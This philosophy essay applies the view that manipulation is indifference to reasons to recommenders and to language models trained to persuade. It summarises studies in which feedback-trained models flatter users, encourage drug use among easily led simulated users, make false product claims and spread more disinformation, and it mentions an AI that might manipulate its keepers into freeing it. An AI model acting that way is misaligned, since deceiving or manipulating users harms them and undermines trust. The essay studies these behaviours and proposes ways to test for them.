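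Realists do better to go back to Stevenson's argument about the dole. The cold man already knows everything the dole would do, so when the sympathetic man's eloquence wins him over, either he has seen something he had missed or he has just become a different sort of person. A realist can say that he had missed a moral fact. An expressivist can also say that he had missed something, but she is then voicing her own sympathy for the poor. A hard-hearted expressivist could equally say that the cold man used to see things clearly and has now become sentimental. To a realist, then, "revealing reasons" is just a flattering name that expressivists give to the conditioning they approve of. The emotivist A. J. Ayer came close to admitting this. In a passage Mahon quotes, he says that if someone agrees with us about the facts but has had a different moral "conditioning", we can't argue with him and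 end up resorting to abuse.

This is a serious objection, but it mainly concerns people like the cold man, who have nothing left to learn except the moral truth. Most of the people Ada talks to aren't like him. Some have never pictured life in a crate, and others would be outraged if anyone treated a dog that way but haven't made the connection. An expressivist can easily say that Ada makes these people notice something.

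Even with the cold man, the sympathetic man's aim matters. He may have wanted the cold man to respond to poverty, or he may have been content for him to respond to a catch in the speaker's voice. Persuaders with these two aims differ whether or not there are moral facts. A realist may have a better explanation of why we should care about this difference, but that is a different claim from the dependence argument's implication that both persuaders would be manipulators if there were no moral facts.

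The argument is no more successful as an argument *for* realism. In the 2012 paper, Sinclair examines arguments that moral practice has some feature, that we ought to be able to vindicate it, and that only realism can. One such feature is the assumption that people can support moral claims with reasons. Sinclair accepts that a good theory should vindicate the features that make moral practice worth having, but he denies that only realists can vindicate the usual examples. The difference between persuasion and manipulation is surely one of the features a good theory should vindicate, but if expressivists can explain how Ada's argument differs from her lie, they can vindicate it too.

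Suppose now that there are moral facts, and that one of them is that factory farming is wrong. We can't infer from this why the animal charity's campaigner chose her argument. She is just as indifferent to reasons as she would be if there were no moral facts.

MacIntyre tells a story that illustrates this. G. E. Moore thought that goodness is a real property that we grasp by intuition, and his admirers in the Bloomsbury group believed that they were detecting it. But John Maynard Keynes, one of those admirers, recalled that whoever could speak with the greatest appearance of conviction won their discussions. Moore would gasp with incredulity, and Lytton Strachey would fall grimly silent. MacIntyre uses the story to explain where emotivism came from, since some of the first emotivists were Moore's pupils. Yet the people in the story were moral realists, and Moore's gasps revealed no more about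 goodness if he was right about it than if he was wrong.

Realism could even make Gorin's process account harder to satisfy, since it requires an influence to vary with the reasons there are. MacIntyre complained that Moore never explained how we grasp the property of goodness. If we have no way of detecting moral facts, Ada would have said the same things to Ben whatever the facts were, so her influence wouldn't track them. She would escape Gorin's charge of manipulation only because her failure to track them wasn't deliberate.

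Realism would add something, though. Ada and Ben's uncle could disagree about family loyalty knowing that one of them was right, whatever either of them felt, even if they never found out which. The cold man could be missing something in the same sense that a colour-blind person is. People who try to reveal moral reasons would also have something to find, as long as some of the moral facts were about what counts in favour of what.

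Even this may be less than realists hope for. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, agrees with him that realism about normative properties is easy to establish, but suggests that the underlying problem is about action rather than truth or reference. Two communities with different moral vocabularies might each state truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, and people would still have to decide which vocabulary to live by. If so, the pork producer could admit that what Ada says is true in her sense of "wrong" and still ask why he should care about that sense.

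### Standards without moral facts

Realists also have to say which standard for reasons is the right one. McPherson argues in *Against Quietist Normative Realism* that they must explain how the correct normative system differs from the alternatives. He directs this argument at quietists, who believe in truths about reasons but think there is little more to say about what those truths consist in. Everyone who talks about revealing reasons needs some standard for what counts as a reason, but needing a standard is different from needing moral facts. The dependence argument gets much of its appeal from treating these two needs as the same.

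A reason can depend on what people have done and agreed to, and a person can still be wrong about it. Chess, one of MacIntyre's own examples, shows how. He imagines a child who gets sweets for playing chess and more sweets for winning. As long as she plays only for the sweets, she has every reason to cheat. Later she may come to enjoy the skills the game calls for, and then cheating would defeat her purpose. Suppose her teacher points out that her queen is in danger. He has shown her a reason to move it, which he wouldn't have done by offering her a sweet to move it. That reason depends on rules that people invented and have changed over the centuries. But the child can't change the rules by herself, and she can be quite wrong about where her queen is safe.

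Blackburn takes a similar view of moral language. In a remark Sinclair quotes, Blackburn compares it to money, because we can't escape its norms any more than we can decide for ourselves what our coins are worth.

It is harder to say what sets the standard in morality. Ben can stop playing chess if he doesn't like the rules, but he can't opt out of morality so easily. If Ada and the pork producer belong to the same society but disagree about pigs, its practice may not settle who is right. MacIntyre thinks that modern societies lack the shared understanding of a good life that moral argument requires. It is debatable whether that makes him a realist in the sense used here. He believes that we can work out the best life for human beings rationally, but he also writes that a morality which belongs to no particular society "is to be found nowhere". At least part of what he thinks modern societies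 lack is a common practice.

Other philosophers look for a standard in how people would respond if they reasoned well. Lillehammer, in *Moral Realism, Normative Reasons, and Rational Intelligibility*, defends such a response-dependent account, on which reasons still concern the nature of a person's options. But Lillehammer (2000), in *Revisionary Dispositionalism and Practical Reason*, gives up hope of explaining reasons without a normative reality independent of our responses. So it isn't obvious that there is a stable position between realism and expressivism.

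We can apply the indifference view without settling this. To decide whether Ada manipulated Ben, we need to know which considerations she treats as relevant to factory farming, and whether she chose her method so that he would respond to them. Her own standard is enough. Critics who say she showed him a *good* reason must rely on their own standard. Klenk's ideal requires that some considerations really do count, which both realists and quasi-realists accept. An influencer with no standard at all would be a harder case, and machines that hold no beliefs about reasons may be such influencers.

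## Whether a machine can be indifferent to reasons

After Ben watches Ada's film on a video site, the site's recommender, a program that ranks videos for each user, plays the video it predicts will keep him watching longest. Tonight that is a clip of a farmer shouting at animal-rights protesters. A dozen similar clips follow, and by midnight Ben thinks that people who worry about pigs are hysterical. If a person had picked the clips this way, Klenk could call that person a manipulator. But indifference sounds like a state of mind, and the recommender may not have states of mind.

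The recommender's not caring about anything isn't enough to make it manipulative, even if we count that as indifference to reasons. A thunderstorm doesn't care about anything either, and it can frighten Ben without revealing any reasons to him, but nobody thinks it manipulates him. If machines can manipulate people, something about them has to take the place of a human manipulator's wish to influence someone.

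People often talk about manipulative machines without settling whether a machine can be indifferent to reasons. For example, some researchers have suggested making a superintelligent AI safer by letting it only answer questions, and one worry is that it might manipulate its keepers into setting it free. In *Manipulative machines*, a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Jessica Pepp and colleagues point out that the usual definition of superintelligence leaves open whether such a system would have any beliefs, desires or intentions.

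### Doing without intentions

Perhaps manipulation doesn't require intentions. Barnhill and Wood both describe it mainly by its effect on the target, and Wood thinks that even an institution such as advertising can manipulate people. But if intentions aren't required, even mud could count as manipulating someone. Pepp and colleagues imagine Jane, who is superstitious about stepping on cracks in the pavement and mistakes a streak of mud for one. The mud causes a false belief and a pointless fear, but it doesn't manipulate her.

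They therefore add the condition that a thing's behaviour is manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence people in the relevant way. The mud isn't there because it frightens people, whereas Facebook's advertising algorithm shows a user an advertisement because she is likely to click on it. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* applies the same idea to a case in which an engineer never meant Instagram's algorithm to show people extreme-right propaganda. The algorithm does so partly because the propaganda gets people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to.

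This separates the recommender from the mud and the thunderstorm by identifying which influences are purposeful, but it doesn't identify which purposeful influences are manipulative. For that, Pepp and colleagues suggest an account like Barnhill's, on which manipulation makes the target fall short of some ideal for beliefs, desires or emotions. Like other theories with an objective standard, this one wouldn't be content-neutral, because whether the recommender manipulated Ben would depend on whether his contempt for the protesters was justified.

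One could instead deny that machines manipulate anyone. In another chapter of the volume, Sven Nyholm describes the view that technologies are only tools people use to do things to each other. He adds that manipulativeness is supposed to be a moral vice, and that no current technology is an agent we can hold responsible for a vice. Graff thinks that algorithmic curation does raise moral problems but that manipulation is the wrong way to analyse them. Denying that machines manipulate may be the most natural view for anyone who takes "indifference" literally. Its drawback is that if a person and a computer each chose clips for Ben by the same rule and with the same effect on him, we would have to criticise the two selections differently.

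Nyholm prefers to say that machines can treat people in a "manipulation-like" way. A robot can have the facial expressions that go with an emotion without feeling anything, and it can play on someone's needs without the agency of a human manipulator. Pepp and colleagues also consider treating talk of machine manipulation as loose, as when we say that a crime scene "suggests" something. Such talk might help us predict what an algorithm will do, or decide how to regulate it. That seems harmless, but we would still need to know which machine influences are like manipulation, which requires a theory of manipulation that leaves out the mental parts.

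Pepp and colleagues find it most promising to ask which concept of manipulation would serve us best, whatever the word means now. They argue that a useful concept would pick out things that repeatedly influence people badly, and would spare lawmakers from having to judge anyone's intentions. This is a good reason to want a concept that covers recommenders, but it doesn't favour Barnhill's ideals over Klenk's indifference as the other half of the theory.

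### Blaming the designers

Perhaps the manipulators are the people behind the recommender. Nyholm suggests seeing companies and their software as teams in which people set the goals, even if the software does most of the work. Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, has said openly that its creators asked how to take up as much of people's time and attention as possible, and that the answer involved "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology".

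But Klenk points out that even here, what Parker intended is only weakly connected to what a particular user sees. Nobody at the video site decided that Ben should watch angry farmers. Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues, also writing in Jongepier and Klenk's volume, argue that this sort of manipulation is emergent, more like collective action than any one person's plan.

Another option is to look for carelessness instead of a plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an algorithm might be manipulative because its designer did not take enough care to keep it from manipulating users. This fits Baron's idea that manipulators are reckless, and it is often a fair criticism of designers. But as a definition it is circular, because we can't tell whether the designer took enough care to prevent manipulative behaviour until we know which behaviour would be manipulative.

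Parmer locates the designers' fault elsewhere, in hiding what their product is for. Parmer's chapter in the same volume discusses the language-learning app Duolingo, which once made money by having learners translate articles for CNN and BuzzFeed as exercises. The translations were only any good if the app really taught people languages, and Parmer doubts that the founders would have offered a useless course even if it had paid as well. So they don't seem to have been indifferent to whether learners had good reason to use the app. Parmer thinks that such designs are manipulative, when they are, because they serve purposes that the designers conceal. (Duolingo made no secret of its deal, but by then it already had about five million active users a month.)

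This explains why people might feel used by an app that has taught them excellent Spanish. It doesn't help much with the recommender, because most people already know that video sites are designed to keep them watching. A notice on the home page saying so wouldn't change how the site picks Ben's clips.

It seems better to separate the question of whether a system manipulates people from that of whom to blame. A designer may take every reasonable precaution and still build a system that manipulates its users. Klenk accepts that there may then be nobody to hold responsible for past manipulation, but he thinks people still have a responsibility to prevent more of it.

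### What the recommender is for

Klenk's own answer is to replace intentions with functions. In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), he says that an influence nobody intended can still be non-accidental if a function explains it. YouTube's recommender, for example, optimises for the time people spend on the site, which is the literal truth behind the metaphor that it "wants" them to stay.

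The other half of the theory is the same for machines as for people. The influence is manipulative unless the aim of revealing reasons helps to explain it. Klenk applies this to YouTube's "watch next" feature, which may recommend an extremist video without checking whether the viewer has reason to watch it.

Klenk borrows a description of systems like the recommender that chose Ben's clips from Christopher Burr and colleagues. The system picks an action, such as recommending a video. The user's response reveals something about his preferences and determines how well the choice scored. The system then adjusts and picks again. If the score is watching time, Ben saw the farmer because he, or people like him, had kept watching similar clips, regardless of whether the clip showed him anything worth knowing.

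The verdict would be the same if the recommender had played him an excellent lecture on animal ethics because he was likely to watch it to the end, just as the campaigner's sound argument didn't clear her. In a similar example from Klenk, the nutrition app Cronometer tells new customers that people who log an activity in their first week tend to keep using it, which is arguably a reason to log one. But if the company sends the message only because it is the most reliable way to get people to log something, it is manipulating them.

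On Klenk's definition, showing that a recommender changes people's moral attitudes isn't enough to show that it manipulates those attitudes. The definition requires the influencer to aim at a particular response, and the response that the recommender's function explains is *watching*. Ben's new opinion of the protesters may be a by-product. If so, the recommender manipulated him into staying up until midnight but not into thinking the protesters are hysterical, although that opinion is probably what Ada would complain about. The case would be different if people who despise protesters watched more videos and the system had come to favour clips that produce this contempt, because the contempt would then help to explain the choice of clips.

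In 2020, Klenk went further, arguing that we can know in advance that some of these systems are manipulative, because aiming to maximise engagement "crowds out" the aim of revealing reasons. He reasoned that nobody can intend two incompatible things, such as leaving a room and staying in it. But these two aims are not incompatible in that way. An airline can try to make as much money as possible from flights that meet its safety standards, and a recommender could maximise watching time among videos that had passed some test of whether they help people understand things. We therefore have to examine how a system works to know whether revealing reasons helps to explain its output.

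The functional version is also broad because the indifference view is, and Klenk admits that it is still hard to recognise manipulation without classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

### Giving reasons and selecting for them

Klenk suggested in 2022 that machines might be almost unable to avoid manipulating people. He wrote that most AI systems couldn't understand causality, let alone the more intricate relation of one thing being a reason for another. If a machine can't grasp reasons, it presumably can't aim to reveal them, and any influence it has will be manipulative.

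In a note to *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk says he is no longer sure whether a machine's lack of agency makes it manipulative or takes it out of "the category of things that can or cannot be manipulative". The second possibility seems more natural if indifference is a mental state. A cat that miaows for its dinner can't grasp its owner's reasons for feeding it either, but it would be odd to conclude that this makes the cat manipulative.

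The claim about what machines can do is now out of date. The language models of 2026 can construct an argument about factory farming, find the weak premise in someone else's, and explain why the opinion of Ben's friends is irrelevant. They can also write and correct mathematical proofs, where an irrelevant step does not help. Philosophers may still deny that this is real understanding, but it lets a system's output depend on whether a consideration supports a conclusion, an ability Klenk thought machines lacked.

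Language models that can recognise good arguments may still manipulate people. Suppose the animal charity replaces its campaigner with a language model. The model writes ten messages to Ben, a second program predicts how likely each is to convert him, and the charity sends the one with the highest score. Like the campaigner, the model can recognise a good argument, and if someone asked it which message contained the best one, it might be right every time. But nobody asks, so its judgement of the arguments has no effect on which message Ben receives.

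A system can also select outputs because they reveal reasons, even if it can't grasp any reasons itself. Suppose a simple tutoring program tries out several explanations of why a triangle's area is half its base times its height, and keeps the one after which most pupils can work out the areas of shapes they haven't seen before. The program knows nothing about geometry, but it keeps that explanation because pupils who have read it can see why the formula works, or at least because of something closely connected with that. On the functional version, this program is less manipulative than the charity's far more intelligent system. Klenk's later account therefore gives grounds to reject his earlier suggestion, even for the machines he had in mind.

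### Who supplies the standard

The tutoring program works because its designers could check whether pupils had understood. It is much harder to say how they would check this if the subject were the ethics of eating pigs.

Ada can want Ben to see whatever really counts for or against factory farming without having a list of what that is, and she can change her mind about what belongs on it halfway through the conversation. This means she can aim at reasons as such. A system that optimises a score can't do this, because somebody has to specify what earns a high score. Telling it to maximise "revealing reasons" wouldn't specify that, just as telling the tutoring program to maximise "geometry" wouldn't.

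Suppose the video site wants to reward clips that show people reasons for their moral attitudes. It could ask users whether a clip helped them think, but people may well say yes to clips that flatter the views they already hold. It could reward clips that appeal to what each user already cares about, which would amount to choosing internal reasons. A clip with a warning that Ben's friends will despise him might then do very well. Or it could pay people to judge whether each clip contains relevant considerations. Ada would give a low mark to a clip with the message that eating pork dishonours one's ancestors, and Ben's uncle would give it a high one, so the company would have to choose between them or average their views.

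Klenk suggests comparing the method someone chose with the one they would have chosen to reveal reasons. This might work well for a lender's website. But for moral persuasion, we can't make the comparison until we know which method would reveal moral reasons, and Ada and the uncle disagree about that.

This problem doesn't affect every verdict. The original recommender ranks clips by watching time, and nothing that anyone would call revealing a reason explains the ranking. Ada, the uncle and the pork producer could therefore all agree that it is indifferent to reasons without deciding what counts as one. They need a standard only when someone says that a system is *not* manipulative because it selects clips that reveal reasons. The functional version can therefore be content-neutral when we use it to judge that a system is manipulative, but this is much harder when we use it to judge that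 a system isn't.

One could reply that the same is true of people, and that we deal with it by asking what the influencer herself takes to be a reason. Ben's aunt didn't manipulate him if she sincerely thought his grandfather's memory mattered. Likewise, we can ask what the video site's designers took to be a reason when they chose the score. If they sincerely tried to reward clips that show people reasons, they are like the aunt, even if they understand the reasons poorly. This seems fair to the designers, but the score is only their attempt to measure what they care about. If the system finds clips that score well but reveal no reasons even by the designers' own standard, their sincerity can't show that those clips revealed reasons to anyone.

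A language model that weighs reasons may seem to avoid the problem. It has picked up from human writing a rough sense of what people treat as relevant to what, so nobody has to give it a list of moral considerations. It can apply this sense to a case its developers never thought of, and it can withdraw an argument when Ben points out a flaw. In these respects it is more like Ada than like the recommender.

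The developers still shaped the model's standard by choosing what to train it on and which answers to reward, and those choices affect how much weight it gives to the suffering of pigs or the memory of grandfathers. But outside influences shaped Ada's standard too, and growing up among vegetarians wouldn't make her a manipulator. It matters more whether the model's weighing of reasons explains what it tells Ben. If it works out which considerations are relevant but then says whatever is most likely to please him, the weighing has no effect on what it says, just as the charity model's assessment of its ten messages had no effect.

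Indifference to reasons may be easier to investigate in a model than in a person. We can't repeat Ada's conversation with Ben to find out whether she would have used an irrelevant argument that worked just as well. We could run the same conversation with a model many times and have it choose between considerations that it predicts will be equally persuasive but that differ in relevance. To avoid taking sides between Ada and the uncle, we could use the model's own judgments, collected separately, to decide which considerations are relevant. This would help show whether the model acts on its own standard, but not whether that standard is good.

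## How AI systems optimized to persuade are classified

Suppose the animal charity's language model has written three messages for Ben. The first sets out the argument about pigs' suffering, the second is a photograph of a miserable piglet with a single line about crates, and the third contains only the claim that his neighbours are turning against factory farming. The charity's prediction program estimates how far each message would shift Ben's opinion on a 100-point scale, and a panel of readers scores each from 0 to 1 for how well it reveals reasons.

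| Message | Shift in opinion | Score for revealing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The argument | 4 points | 0.9 |
| The piglet | 6 points | 0.3 |
| The neighbours | 7 points | 0 |

If the charity only maximizes the effect, it sends the message about the neighbours. It would have sent that message whatever scores the panel had given, so revealing reasons doesn't help explain the choice, and the message is manipulative on Klenk's account. If the argument would have shifted Ben's opinion by 8 points, the charity would have sent him the argument instead, but the score still wouldn't have affected its choice.

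A charity with some scruples could send whichever message has the highest value of *shift + w × score*. Here *w* is the number of points of opinion the charity would give up to raise the score from 0 to 1. The argument's total is 4 + 0.9*w*, the piglet's is 6 + 0.3*w*, and the neighbours' is 7. The argument beats the neighbours when 0.9*w* is more than 3, which means that *w* has to be more than 10/3. It beats the piglet at the same point, because 0.6*w* then exceeds 2. (When *w* is exactly 10/3, all three totals are 7.)

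So indifference to reasons can come in degrees. A charity whose *w* is 3 sends Ben the same message as one whose *w* is 0, but it isn't completely indifferent. It would have given up 2.7 points to send him the argument, but sending it meant giving up 3. This is compatible with Klenk's all-or-nothing verdicts on single messages, because the weight describes the charity's general policy, which can be seen only across many messages.

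Even if the weight is large, the charity will abandon reasons for a big enough effect. If *w* is 5, the argument's total is 8.5, but a message with a score of 0 would still win if it shifted Ben's opinion by 9 points. The charity could instead refuse to send anything that scores below 0.8 and choose the most effective of the rest. It would then send the argument no matter how well the other messages worked. This rule is more like the condition the honest salesman puts on his sales.

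### What training for effect produces

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested a system much like the charity's. Nearly 77,000 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a set position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers trained another model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. In some conditions, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the participant saw the one predicted to change their mind most.

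With open-source models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked about as well. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. It also reduced accuracy. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction and 78% under the others. Models told to reframe an issue in moral terms that would appeal to the listener were less persuasive than models given no particular strategy.

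A model's persuasiveness depended on how many checkable claims it made. The most persuasive combination of methods produced about 22 per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, but the falsehoods don't seem to have helped. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. So a system selected for persuasiveness may argue from facts because facts work, just as the campaigner uses sound arguments because they work on people like Ben.

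However, a fact can be accurate without being a reason for the conclusion. The number of pigs in Denmark is easy to check but has no bearing on whether factory farming is wrong. The experiment measured whether claims were accurate, not whether they were relevant. Its results also don't show whether people weighed the facts or were just impressed by how many there were.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied models competing for an audience's approval. Two small open models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and 20 readers simulated by another model chose between rival versions. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions. In the election task, a trained Llama model beat its untrained version in about 55% of contests, while the share of its messages containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%, even though it was instructed to stay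 truthful.

On social media, the disinformation rate of the other model, Qwen, rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. El and Zou correctly report this as a 188.6% increase, though that sounds more alarming than the rates themselves. Llama's rate on the same task fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Both models were trained to please the same kind of audience, and neither was rewarded for accuracy. On Klenk's account, the fall is no reason to think Llama had become less indifferent to reasons. Accuracy presumably happened to coincide with what the simulated readers liked. El and Zou checked only the sales task with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

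In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring indifference itself. Their Bullshit Index compares the probability a model assigns to a statement being true, which they estimate from its answers to multiple-choice questions, with whether the model asserts the statement. The index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between the two. If the model is equally likely to assert a statement whatever probability it assigns, *r* is 0 and the index is 1. If its assertions closely follow those probabilities, the index is near 0.

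Liang and colleagues applied this to shopping assistants before and after training that rewarded them for satisfying users. When an assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it 21% of the time before training and 85% after. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the rate of such claims rose from 12% to 68%. The index rose by almost 0.3. What the models said depended less on the truth, although they had not become much more confused about it.

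This is good evidence of indifference to truth, in Frankfurt's sense. But the index is also low for a consistent liar, who reliably asserts the opposite of what he believes, so it would not detect manipulative lies like Ada's. It can also be low for a model that says only what it believes but chooses truths that mislead. Liang and colleagues measured this selective use of truths separately, and found that it became more common and more harmful to customers after training.

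In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users wanted encouragement to do things like take drugs, and rewarded the model for giving it. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It gave opposite advice to two versions of the same user who differed only in character. When users asked about politics, models learned to agree with them, however extreme their views.

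These users were simulated, so the experiment shows what such training can produce, not how often it happens. But it gives clear evidence that the advice changed because the reward changed, since someone who is easily led has no better reason to take drugs than anyone else, and probably has a worse one.

These experiments are about policies, products and personal advice, so we should be careful in applying them to moral attitudes. Klenk cites a 2023 study by Krügel and colleagues as evidence that generative AI can affect people's moral judgments, but he says it is unclear whether that influence was manipulation. Measuring how much people change their minds won't tell us whether they were manipulated. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI systems could change minds better than human experts, but a system could do that by giving better reasons or by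 being more indifferent to them.

### Facts, flattery and balance

Three hypothetical models talk to Ben about factory farming. The first fills its replies with facts, and a program picks the replies that are expected to change his mind the most. The second has learned from thumbs-up ratings to tell him his views are remarkably perceptive. The third has learned to set out the best moral arguments on each side.

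| Model | Sunstein | Gorin | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-filled | Probably not manipulative, if Ben can weigh the facts | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Flattering | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Balanced | Not manipulative | Not manipulative, if its arguments vary with the reasons | Depends on why it gives balanced arguments |

The definitions differ most clearly on the fact-filled model. On Sunstein's 2015 definition, it doesn't seem very manipulative, because it gives Ben a great deal to think about. But it might give him too much. Conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment averaged nine minutes, and nobody can properly consider 22 claims in that time. False claims would also count against the model. If the claims are true and Ben has a week to consider them, though, Sunstein's definition gives little reason to call the model manipulative.

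Gorin would object that the influence deliberately fails to track reasons. Somebody chose the conclusion before the conversation began, and the same model would have argued just as energetically for factory farming if the pork producer had been using it. The considerations it offers depend on what moves people. The model may not act deliberately, but the people who set it up this way do. Klenk would count the influence as manipulation simply because Ben received the replies on account of their predicted effect.

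The flattering model is manipulative on all three accounts, though they may differ on what it has done. Flattery gives Ben nothing to reflect on, and it varies with his opinions instead of with the reasons for them. Klenk's account also considers which response the training favoured. Here that was a thumbs-up, so the model manipulates Ben into approving of its replies. He may also become surer of his opinions about pigs, but that could be a by-product, like the opinions he picked up from the video site's recommender.

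The balanced model isn't necessarily safe on every account of manipulation. Sunstein can judge it by what it offers Ben, which is the materials for a good decision. But a balanced answer doesn't always reveal reasons. If the arguments on one side are much worse, giving both sides equal space misleads people about how strong they are. A model can also learn to sound fair by being vague, and may then reveal very little. The most common fault Liang and colleagues found in political answers was the use of "weasel words" such as "it could be argued".

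For Klenk, it also matters why the training rewarded balance. Suppose the company's raters gave high marks to answers that helped them see what was at stake. Then the model tells Ben what it does partly because such answers reveal reasons. Now suppose the company used these raters only because balanced answers keep people subscribed, and would switch to flattery if flattery sold better. It seems best to say that the model isn't manipulating Ben but that the company is indifferent to his reasons. That indifference will affect Ben when the company retrains the model.

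### Why labelling tactics can't detect indifference

Researchers usually test models for manipulation by looking for manipulative tactics in the models' writing. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 13 models advise a simulated user in 1,000 scenarios. An AI judge scored each conversation for 15 tactics, including flattery, false urgency and emotional blackmail. Such scores can be useful, because emotional blackmail is seldom the best way to show someone a reason, and a model that often uses it deserves a closer look.

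But the charity might send Ben the argument about pigs because *w* is 5, or because *w* is 0 and the argument would shift his opinion by 8 points. Klenk's verdicts on the two cases differ, but a judge who reads only the message has to label both the same way. Better lists of tactics wouldn't help the judge, because the text is identical in both cases.

The judge in *CogManip* also sees the reasoning that a model writes out before it replies, which helps if that reasoning is candid. But when Williams and colleagues had their trained models reason before answering, the models nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. As with Mike's guilt trip, we would still have to ask whether the explanation was true.

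Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) looked instead at effects. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, 1,035 people asked an AI for everyday advice. In most conditions the AI had a hidden aim, either harmful (such as making users dependent on it) or benign. The researchers then ran several existing manipulation detectors on the conversations and found that the scores barely correlated with how far people's beliefs moved. The best predictor, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14.

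Shen and colleagues conclude that safety research should also measure changes in belief. That makes sense for finding out which systems have the most influence. But a detector of *manipulation* doesn't need to measure belief change, because manipulation can leave beliefs unchanged and honest arguments can also change them. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) treats a significant shift in opinion as a sign of successful "persuasion and manipulation". By that measure, if the argument about pigs shifted Ben's opinion by 8 points, it would be the most worrying of the charity's three messages.

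### Tests of what a system selects for

We can learn more by changing the options and seeing what the system chooses. But offering it two equally persuasive messages that differ in relevance reveals only complete indifference to relevance, because a system that gives relevance even a tiny weight *w* will always pick the more relevant one.

To measure *w*, we can make the irrelevant message gradually more effective until the system switches to it. Suppose the relevant message, the argument, has a shift of 4 points and a score of 0.9, and the irrelevant message has a score of 0. The system will switch when the irrelevant message's shift exceeds 4 + 0.9*w*. If it switches at 5.8 points, *w* is 2. A system that never switches seems to have a minimum standard and not just a preference. Real models don't contain a number *w*, but we could still measure how much persuasive effect they will give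 up for a better reason.

The result depends on who scores the reasons, so we could run the test once with Ada's scores and once with Ben's uncle's. If the system gives up some persuasive effect to use reasons the uncle scores highly, but not to use reasons Ada scores highly, they have learned something about its standard and can return to debating which standard is better.

A related test, used by Williams and colleagues, keeps the issue the same and changes the audience. Good teachers tailor their messages all the time, so tailoring alone isn't suspicious. It becomes suspicious when the supposed reasons change with the listener's weaknesses, or when the model's message to one person calls a consideration decisive and its message to another calls it worthless.

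When we know how researchers or companies trained a system, we can look at the objective directly, without a test. Hackenburg and colleagues ranked replies only by predicted persuasion. But the ranking only chose among replies from models with earlier training, and across all the conditions 81% of the claims were accurate. The ranking also added much less to the persuasiveness of commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were so alike.

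If earlier training had ensured that every candidate reply revealed reasons, picking the most persuasive one would be like maximizing an airline's profits while operating only safe flights. So the objective used for the final choice can't alone show that revealing reasons plays no part in what a system tells people. We also need to know what excluded other replies from the candidates, which outsiders usually can't find out for commercial models.

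Another approach is to tell people how they are being influenced and see whether the influence still works, much as Dowding and Oprea's hypothetical disclosure test suggests. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, gave 488 people advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. When the interface pointed out the AI's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation, people's beliefs moved 78% less towards that aim. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that even a short general warning roughly halved the effect of political persuasion among 3,208 Americans, without significantly reducing their trust in AI overall.

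These results are useful for protecting people, but they don't show that the influence people resisted was manipulative, because a warning can also make people ignore a good argument. If Ben learned how the charity's campaigner was paid, he might stop listening before she mentioned the pigs. Orchinik and Rand say future work should look for ways to make people more discerning, not just more sceptical.

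A better experiment would vary both the warning and the quality of the reasons. Some people would get the argument about pigs and others the message about the neighbours, each with or without a warning. If the warning weakened the effect of the message but not of the argument, that would suggest the argument had worked by showing people a reason, though it wouldn't show why the charity sent it.

### Designing for reasons and gaming the score

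Klenk wants designers to aim for systems that don't manipulate. His 2024 research agenda divides the work into a conceptual stage to settle what manipulation is, an empirical stage to find out what the people affected think, and a design stage. Designers repeat these stages until they have specific requirements. Those requirements depend on how manipulation is defined. If manipulation has to be hidden, a notice saying that the charity's messages come from a persuasion program might be enough. On the indifference view, the notice wouldn't solve the problem, because the program would still choose messages in the same way.

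Klenk also suggests, like Pepp and colleagues, that we might choose a definition partly for its practical benefits, apart from how well it fits ordinary speech. Defining manipulation as hidden influence, for example, may encourage people to train the public to spot it and leave the manipulators alone. He doesn't settle how much practical benefits should count. Those benefits may not favour the indifference view, since regulators would find a list of banned tactics much easier to apply.

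If designers adopt Klenk's view, they can use his test, which compares what a system said with what it would have said to reveal reasons. The test works well in the charity's original case, where the charity's program sent the message about the neighbours and a program that maximized the score would have sent the argument. But if the argument would shift Ben's opinion by 8 points, both programs would send it, and the test wouldn't detect a problem. Designers therefore need to compare many cases, including some in which the best reason isn't the most effective message.

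Designers could also ask people to label manipulative replies and train models to avoid them. Klenk points out that people aren't especially good at spotting manipulation, and that their idea of it often differs from philosophers'. He also imagines an AI that persuades its users that covert influence is legitimate. If designers then took their definition of manipulation from those users, the AI would have changed the standard used to judge it.

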